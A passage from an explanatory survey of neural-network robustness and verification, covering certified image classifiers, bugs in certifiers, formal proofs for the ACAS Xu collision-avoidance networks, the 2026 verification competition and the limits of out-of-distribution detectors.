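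Smoothing already had higher certified accuracy in 2019 than LipNeXt has now, at both radii. A certificate for radius 0.5 also covers LipNeXt's smaller radius of 0.14, so the smoothed classifier certified at least 49 percent there. Evaluations of smoothing typically use at most 1,000 images because they take so much computation. This leaves an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap. Smoothing has also improved since 2019. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the current practice, in which a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, removes most of the noise before an off-the-shelf classifier votes. LipNeXt's advantages are its speed and a proof without sampling error.

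Adversarial training, which provides no proof, gives the best scores against stronger attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result on CIFAR-10. Its network classified about 74 percent of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, when each brightness value could change by up to 8 levels. Mądry and colleagues reached 46 percent in 2017, and Brau and colleagues still list 74 percent as the record in 2026.

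LipNeXt's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher, at 81.7 percent, but it covers only changes within a radius of 36/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than 12 times that radius. At 108/255, about a quarter of that distance, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 55.8 percent. The 74 percent is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, while a certified score is a lower limit, because some images without a certificate may still be stable.

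Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million generated images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. To estimate the computation needed for further progress, they trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90 percent. Reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs. The exact figure is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond any network they trained and assumes that methods stay the same, but it still makes scale alone unlikely to solve the problem. Certified networks also improve slowly with more data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

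People also label only about 90 percent of the attacked images correctly, according to a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues. In roughly a tenth of the images, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The usual assumption that a small change does not change the correct label therefore fails for some of these tiny photographs, and a classifier that kept its answer on those images would be wrong.

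### What the proof leaves out

A stable answer can still be wrong. LipNeXt's better ImageNet network misclassifies 43 percent of the test images, and it computes a radius for those the same way as for the rest. Researchers can check test answers against the labels, but a user with a new image sees only an answer and a radius. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer while the model is in use, and no current method comes close to that. A photo of a toaster can also get the answer "cat" with a certificate, and proving that a classifier has low confidence far from its training data requires other methods.

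The proof also covers only one measure of distance. Brightening a whole 224 by 224 image by a single level moves it by 1.52, which is outside both of LipNeXt's radii, though no person would notice the change. Shifting the picture by one pixel can move it much further, and adding a wig does. LipNeXt may well handle such changes correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Researchers can derive certificates for other measures. Brau and colleagues describe one for text classifiers in which the radius is a number of edits, such as inserting or deleting a character. Each new measure needs its own calculation, and defenders have to anticipate the kind of change it should cover before an attacker uses it.

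Lipschitz certificates are also unavailable for the standard transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Its attention layers compare parts of the input by multiplying them with each other, so the output can change faster the larger the input values are, and no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. The function $x^2$ has the same problem, since its slope $2x$ grows without limit. Researchers have built attention layers that avoid the multiplication, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing can use a transformer as its base classifier, because the smoothing proof makes no assumption about the network.

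Comparisons between certified methods may be less reliable than they appear, because results can vary widely with the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks that differed only in their seed on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then used an exact solver to look for proofs that each network's answers on 100 test images were stable. They could certify an average of 54.3 percent of the answers, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks. On images of frost on Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

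Choosing the seed whose network has the most certificates doesn't reliably help. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and checked whether networks with many certificates on one half also had many on the other. The networks for digits did, but for the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31 at some distances.

Le and Cao found no confidence intervals in 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt's, and the largest improvement any of them reported was under 10 points. The criticism is fair, but the 28.9 points probably don't apply to LipNeXt. The ten networks had ordinary training, which did nothing to enlarge the gaps, and the figure comes from the distance at which the networks differed most. Repeated training runs of LipNeXt would show how much its results vary. Until then, its half-point lead over BRONet at the smaller radius means little. The certificates are unaffected,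 since each one concerns a particular trained network.

### When the certifier is wrong

The program that issues a certificate can contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) identifies three ways to make the software for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* certify unstable answers.

One came from floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Tobler and colleagues built a toy network with two weights of about $10^{-38}$, close to the smallest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold at full precision. Rounding turned its computed Lipschitz constant into 0. A constant of 0 means that no change to the input can affect the scores, so the program certified every answer at every distance.

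The other two were programming errors. When all classes had the same score, the program certified the answer against changes of any size, although even the slightest could alter it. The other error, which had the largest effect, was in estimating how much a matrix stretches vectors. The program repeatedly multiplied a vector by the matrix and its transpose, each time dividing the vector by its length. The programmers had added $10^{-9}$ to that length to avoid dividing by zero. For very small weights, this addition was larger than the length and made the estimated stretch much too small.

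To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained a digit classifier with no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which doesn't change the network's answers. The program then certified 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images as correct and stable within a distance of 1.58. Attacks within that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. Anyone could publish such a network and cite the certifier's output as proof that it is robust.

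Even without the error, the method approaches the true stretch from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches it from above and calculates with exact fractions. They proved the program correct with Dafny, a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, the new program certified 95.74 percent of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76 percent for the old one. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10.

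The proof still had a gap, because it assumed that the network itself ran in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that an attacker who controls the weights can exploit this. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. These changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases small differences between the scores. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of them. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. Similar tampering produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, 7.9 percent of the total. On unaltered networks,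 the same search found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii.

To correct for this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores and subtracts that from the gap. This lowers certified accuracy only from 95.40 to 95.17 percent for the digit classifier, but from 35.95 to 16.96 percent for the CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 figure is 27.52 percent if the developer first measures the rounding errors by running the network at higher precision. With 16-bit numbers, the method certifies no predictions.

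Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with 16-bit numbers, and their certificates assume its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Brau and colleagues caution that the constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. Murray's search suggests that rounding rarely matters on ordinary images when nobody has tampered with the weights, but Murray used networks far smaller than LipNeXt and ran them at 32 bits.

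## A collision-avoidance network checked over its whole input range

Each LipNeXt certificate covers only tiny changes to one image. When a network has only a few input variables, a single proof can cover far more, sometimes every input the network could receive. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that guides drones away from other aircraft.

ACAS Xu gives a drone one of five pieces of advice. It can stay on course ("clear of conflict"), or it should turn left or right, either weakly, at 1.5 degrees per second, or strongly, at 3. The advice depends on seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose safe vertical separation, and the previous advice. Engineers scored each piece of advice in advance for millions of situations and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system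 looks up the nearest situation and picks the advice with the best score.

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a thinned-out version needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to imitate the table. With an ordinary training loss, small errors in the scores often changed which advice came out best, and the network gave the same turning advice as the table in only 72 to 74 percent of cases. Penalising errors more heavily when they underrated the best advice or overrated other advice raised the figure to 90 to 94 percent. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures because it smooths out the jumps between table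 entries.

A later version has 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values). This fixes two of the seven inputs, so each network takes only the other five. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

### Stating safety as a property of a region

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network can still fail on an input between the simulated ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, instead wrote down statements of the form

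$$\text{for every } x \text{ in the region } R,\ \text{the output } f(x) \text{ satisfies } P.$$

The region gives a range for each input, such as a distance between 250 and 400 feet. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input in $R$ that violates $P$. Finding one refutes the property, and the input itself is a counterexample. If the program proves that no such input exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these five:

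| Property | Situations covered | Required advice | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying towards the drone, both fast | anything but "clear of conflict" | proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| φ5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, approaching from the left | strong right | proved | 5 hours |
| φ6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead, with nearly opposite heading | "clear of conflict" | proved | 50 hours |
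| φ7 | Any position, heading and speed, with 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost | no strong turn | unfinished | – |
| φ8 | Intruder behind, flying roughly the same way, after "weak left" advice | "clear of conflict" or weak left | refuted | 11 hours |

The counterexample to φ8 revealed a real fault. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

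A violation can also mean that the property itself was wrong. Property φ2 required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

### A proof for two units

The networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. So $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. A toy network with one input and two such units shows how a proof works:

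$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that $y$ stays below 1.5.

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries a range of possible values through the network. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to output 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

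Splitting the first unit into its two cases solves the problem. If $x$ is at least 0, the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so $y=x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is below 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, so $y=-x$, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for every input.

Branch and bound repeats this on a larger scale. The program computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose, it splits a unit or an input range and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample.

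Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Using this line for both units gives

$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1,$$

which proves the property without any split. The lines work better than intervals here because they keep track of the fact that both units depend on the same $x$. The most successful current programs combine bounds of this kind with branch and bound.

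### Why the general problem is hard

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

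Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can evaluate this clause as

$$1-\max(0,\,1-(a+b+c)),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all clauses. Its output reaches the number of clauses only if some input satisfies all of them, so checking whether it can do so solves the puzzle. (Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

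This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier. Reluplex postpones splitting. It lets the values before and after a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent, repairs them, and splits the unit only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units often made it unnecessary to split the rest. On φ8, the program never had more than 69 nested splits.

### What verifiers manage in 2026

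The ACAS Xu properties have become a standard test in an annual competition for verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. The test has 186 network-property pairs, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three programs settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, took 0.37 seconds to refute φ7, which Reluplex had been unable to settle, showing that the network does sometimes advise a strong turn when the aircraft are well separated in height.

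Reluplex had reported one proof and 35 violations of φ2 across 36 networks. On the same networks, the 2026 programs found two proofs and 34 violations, so one of Reluplex's counterexamples was probably spurious. Katz and colleagues had warned that rounding errors could make Reluplex's answers unreliable.

The competition also included much larger networks:

| Test | Parameters per network | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
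|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its properties allow changes to only a single pixel. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer tests removed properties that a simple method could prove, so the results understate what the program can do on a random image. Like the certificates for LipNeXt, all three image tests cover only small changes to given images, not the whole input range.

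Training a network to resist attacks doesn't always make it easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen used α,β-CROWN to check 60,000 properties of six robustly trained image classifiers, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 5 percent of the properties overall and on 14 percent for the worst network.

Eight of the 13 verifiers also gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. α,β-CROWN gave only one, in a test whose designers had hidden counterexamples that are hard to find. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the designers of that test had removed properties with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. It is easy to check a counterexample by running the network on it, but harder to check a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require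 proofs that a separate program can check.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Having few inputs made the ACAS Xu proofs feasible, but it mattered just as much that each input is a physical quantity. An engineer can therefore describe a dangerous situation as a set of ranges and say what the network should do in it, and anyone who understands the units can check that description.

A driverless car's camera network needs to satisfy something like "if a pedestrian is in this image, report a pedestrian". Its inputs are brightness values, and no one has a formula for which combinations of them show a pedestrian. Such a formula could replace the network. Without one, a faster verifier would not help, because there is no precise statement for a verifier to prove.

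One way around the problem is to put an image-generating network in front of the network that reads the images. In a competition test by Feiyang Cai and colleagues, the generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a car ahead. One number is the distance to the car, and the other four vary the surroundings. The other network estimates the distance from the image. The combined network has only five inputs, and it is easy to write the property that the estimated distance must stay close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted 12.

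But these proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover fog if the generator never draws it. They also apply only if the generator draws the car at the requested distance.

### Checking the whole control loop

Even perfect advice at one moment doesn't guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other. The drone turns, the intruder moves, and the network receives new inputs that depend on its earlier advice. Katz and colleagues did not determine whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

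Answering this also requires a model of how the aircraft move. If $x$ is the current state and $f(x)$ the network's advice, let $g(x,f(x))$ be the state one step later. A verifier can start with a range of states, compute a range that contains all possible next states, and repeat. Each step makes the range somewhat looser, as in the interval example, so after many steps it may be too wide for the verifier to prove anything.

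Another method avoids following the system through time. It looks for a set $S$ that contains only safe states and satisfies

$$g(x,f(x))\in S \quad\text{for every } x\in S.$$

A system that starts in $S$ can then never leave it, so checking a single step covers unlimited time. The competition's cersyve test uses this idea on control tasks with two to six state variables. Three programs settled all 12 of its properties, proving six and refuting six.

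The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model $g$ is accurate. In another test, two programs settled all 80 stability properties of a controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. To keep the problem simple, the designers had replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof for that combination doesn't apply to a real quadrotor unless someone also bounds the approximation error. For ACAS Xu, the model would have to include sensor errors, wind and the intruder's behaviour, which nobody can guarantee.

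### Falling back on a trusted system

When developers can't prove that a network is safe everywhere, they can use it only where they have a proof and let a simpler, trusted system take over elsewhere. ACAS Xu already has such a system, its original lookup table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) describes "safety nets" that keep the parts of the table for inputs where the network is known to be unreliable, and use them there instead of the network.

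These parts may be large. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. Where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", the networks gave the same advice in 92 to 99 percent of cases. Where its advice was a turn, they matched it in only 57 to 70 percent, far below the 90 to 94 percent that Julian and colleagues reported for their network. Part of the difference may come from the size of the tables. Julian and colleagues used 120 million table entries in total, while Boniol and colleagues used nearly 90 million for each of the five previous pieces of advice. The comparison still shows how little the ten properties cover, because a network can satisfy most of them and often differ from the table when the drone needs to turn. Every part of the table that developers keep also uses some of the memory that the network was supposed to save.

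The design works only if the system can detect when it has left the region the proof covers. ACAS Xu can do this by comparing its five inputs with known limits, but the limits need a margin because its sensors can be wrong. The system must also hand over control early enough for the fallback to avoid the collision. For a camera network, deciding whether an image falls within the region the proof covers may be as hard as the original task.

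Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the network with binary decision diagrams compressed from the table. These diagrams store a long series of yes-or-no questions compactly by merging parts that lead to the same answers. They give the same advice as the table for every entry, and a program can check properties on them directly. But they don't store the scores, which Julian and colleagues explain ACAS Xu uses to weigh several possible positions when its sensors are uncertain and to combine advice about several intruders. A system with only the diagrams would need another way to do both.

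### Evidence for aviation regulators

Aircraft makers need approval from certification authorities before they can use machine learning in safety-critical functions. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, says that approval requires high-assurance design and verification methods, and that checking a network's correctness and robustness is a crucial step in showing that it has no unintended functions. The company contributed a realistic test to the competition to bring verification researchers and the industry closer. In 2023 the company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report on using formal verification as evidence for learned components.

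In the Collins test, a network uses sensor data to predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties to be checked limit how much the prediction may change when readings are off by 5 to 40 percent. Others require it to move in the right direction when readings shift, or to stay within a given range for inputs in given ranges. Seven programs settled all 62 properties, proving 45 and refuting 17. A developer could include the proofs in an application for approval, but a regulator would still have to judge whether these were the right properties to prove.

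### Extending the approach to AI in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes applying this kind of reasoning to AI systems far more general than ACAS Xu. A guaranteed safe system would need three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

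The proposal starts from the high safety standards for critical infrastructure. AI systems may soon be at least as critical and should then meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their system is safe, so regulators would not have to prove it dangerous.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to write the first two parts for a general system. "Do not harm people" has the same problem as "a pedestrian is in this image", and a world model would have to predict how people react to what the system does. If the model omits the way harm occurs, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is flawless. Specifications are difficult even for a small system, since experts wrote φ2 in terms of five physical quantities and then changed their minds about it.

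One reply is that the guarantee doesn't have to be absolute, since an upper limit on the probability of harm would be useful. A world model can also be deliberately pessimistic, for example by allowing an intruder to make any turn its aircraft can physically make. Developers could begin with narrow tasks in which harm is easy to define, such as controlling a power grid. Writing φ2 down was useful despite the mistake, because the violations forced the researchers to decide what they wanted. These replies are convincing for machines with measurable inputs and known physics, but they don't provide a specification for a general assistant that anyone can ask for anything.

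Of the three parts, the verifier has improved most visibly. An AI model wrote most of Vibecheck, a verifier that came second in the 2026 competition without a wrong answer, over two months. But the proofs are still far from covering a chatbot. The networks in the competition's safeNLP test classify sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units then classifies the list. The designers defined the regions by generating rewordings of a sentence and drawing the smallest box around their lists of numbers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 properties, proving 418 and refuting 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier and not the language model in front of it, and a rewording that the designers did not generate may fall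 outside the box.

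## Detectors that flag unfamiliar images

ACAS Xu can compare its five inputs with known limits. No such check works for photographs, because a picture of a toaster consists of the same kind of brightness values as a picture of a cat. Developers of image classifiers therefore often add an out-of-distribution detector, which computes a familiarity score for each image and flags the image if the score is below a threshold. The flagged image can go to a person, or the classifier can abstain. (Some abstaining classifiers have guaranteed error rates, but these detectors don't.)

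Most detectors don't require retraining the classifier. The developer computes a score from numbers the classifier already produces, tests it on familiar images held back from training, and usually sets the threshold so that 95 percent of those images pass.

### Three familiarity scores

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which is the classifier's usual score for its predicted class, computed from the raw scores $z_k$:

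$$s_{\text{prob}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a cat photo gets 14 for "cat" and 10 for "dog", while a toaster gets 4 and 0. Both end up with a probability of 0.98 for "cat", so the detector can't tell them apart. The energy score also takes the overall level into account:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

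It is 14.02 for the cat and 4.02 for the toaster. This helps only if unfamiliar images really do get lower raw scores.

The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features instead, the list of numbers $h(x)$ in the layer just before the raw scores. The developer computes the average feature list $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features usually vary around these averages. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class:

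$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each difference by the usual spread in that direction. A difference of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but 400 where the standard deviation is 0.1.

### Results on near and far images

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image $x$ gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar image $x'$, with ties counting half:

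$$P(s(x)>s(x'))+\tfrac12P(s(x)=s(x')).$$

Guessing gives 0.5. They also report FPR95, a false-positive rate in which "positive" confusingly means familiar. It is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when its threshold lets 95 percent of familiar images pass. The other 5 percent of familiar images are wrongly flagged, which is what "false alarm" ordinarily means.

The standard benchmark is OpenOOD, whose enlarged version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. It separates near cases, where new classes resemble the familiar ones, from far cases, where the style or subject also differs. The table gives two sets of results from 2026. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a score based on the class probabilities of an ordinary network. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*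 (2026) uses a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches text.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Detector | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SSB-hard (near) | class probabilities | 0.717 | 77% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | class probabilities | 0.828 | 52% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | vision-language | 0.842 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | class probabilities | 0.869 | 48% |
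| ImageNet | Textures (far) | vision-language | 0.967 | 18% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (far) | class probabilities | 0.913 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | vision-language | 0.918 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | handwritten digits (far) | vision-language | 1.000 | 0% |

Detectors can reliably tell digits from photographs, but on the near ImageNet sets both detectors miss more than half of the unfamiliar images. AUROC alone can mislead because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. On NINCO, the vision-language detector has the higher AUROC but misses more unfamiliar images at the usual threshold.

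These results may not carry over to other kinds of images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most methods on natural photographs, and it retunes them for each benchmark. A detector may also respond to how a collection was put together instead of what the pictures show. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) avoids this by taking its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set.

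### Most alarms can be false

AUROC also ignores how rare unfamiliar images are. Suppose a hospital's classifier receives 100,000 images and one in 1,000 is unfamiliar. A detector that catches 80 percent of unfamiliar images finds 80 of the 100. If it also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the 99,900 familiar images, that adds 4,995 alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{80}{80+4{,}995}\approx 1.6\%.$$

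This would be a good detector by the standards of the table, about as good as the vision-language model on Textures. A flagged image is 16 times as likely as an average one to be unfamiliar. But staff who find nothing wrong with 98 out of 100 flagged images will probably stop checking them. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08 percent while the detector still caught as many unfamiliar images.

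The false-alarm rate may also be higher in use than planned. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used training data to set thresholds for a 10 percent false-alarm rate. On new data of the familiar kind, the rate averaged 19.4 percent across 96 combinations of data and network, because the features varied more than they had in training.

Some detectors adapt to new inputs by adding the recent ones that look least familiar to a collection of unfamiliar examples. When nearly all inputs are familiar, this collection fills up with unusual but familiar ones, and the detector then flags more inputs like them. In Balachandran's tests with few unfamiliar inputs, arriving in bursts, more than 90 percent of the collection ended up being familiar, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Checking each addition against a fixed set of trusted examples stops this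 feedback. But without labels, no method can always distinguish a change in the familiar data from the arrival of unfamiliar inputs that resemble rare familiar ones.

### Scores that answer another question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these detectors have a problem that tuning alone can't fix. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it correctly classified 95 percent of test images from those classes. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The network didn't need features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, so its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. When used to flag the dogs as unfamiliar, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

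A distance score measures whether an image has unusual features, and a probability score measures whether the classifier's probability is split between classes, but neither measures whether the image came from a different source. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier rightly splits its probability between them even though the photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images from new classes, probability-based scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. Detectors also often mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped surfaces as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, scores computed from the raw class scores missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average.

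Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for four ImageNet networks to find out how well the networks' features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images at best. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both kinds of image. A real detector can't be trained this way because nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance. When tested on further images from both sources, even the oracle confused some ImageNet photographs with images from similar new classes. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

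The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, largely because it gives weight to features that don't help. Keeping only the directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar set raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made the score worse on others, so a developer would need to know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

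### Why more training does not remove the error

Larger networks learn more features, some of which separate new classes from familiar ones, but detection improves slowly with size. Even with the largest network in the comparison, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was above 5 percent on new classes similar to the familiar ones. The best of six practical scores consistently performed worse than the oracle.

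Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the added images. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered pictures of familiar classes. This loss outweighs the better detection under covariate shift, where the network should usually classify a grainy scan correctly.

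Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network flagged bottles and cans but often missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Another idea is to train several networks and flag images on which they disagree. But with enough training data, the networks agree on almost all images, including unfamiliar ones.

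A seemingly more direct approach, modelling which inputs are common in the training data and flagging the rest, can also fail, as a small example by Li and colleagues shows. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution centred at 0, and unfamiliar inputs come from the same distribution centred at 2. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. The AUROC of this model is 0.86. A wrong model centred far to the left assigns higher probability to smaller numbers, and its AUROC approaches 0.92. Telling the two kinds of input apart depends on how likely an input is under one distribution relative to the other, which can't be determined from familiar data alone.

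### Where detectors are still useful

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection works reasonably well in practice despite pessimistic theoretical results, perhaps because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. The experiment with the extra class partly supports them, since the method worked when the training examples resembled the unfamiliar images that came later. A hospital that expects knee X-rays to end up in its chest X-ray system by mistake can collect some and train on them. This works well for accidents that someone can foresee, but poorly against an attacker, who can choose images of a kind the developers left out.

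Testing a detector requires images from classes the network wasn't trained on. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a simple way to obtain them, which is to leave one or more classes out of the training set and use them for evaluation. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) shows how the test fails if those classes stay in the training set. On one split of a document benchmark called Tobacco, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network had been trained on memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC was 0.911.

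This leak came from how one split was built, and it doesn't seem to be widespread. Balachandran derived a warning sign from it and checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The sign appeared for only one pair, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to how similar the two are. Other mistakes have been more common. In some older sets of "unfamiliar" images for ImageNet, more than half of the pictures contained objects from familiar classes, so researchers built the hand-checked NINCO set.

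### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Given enough examples, it would have to come as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs were.

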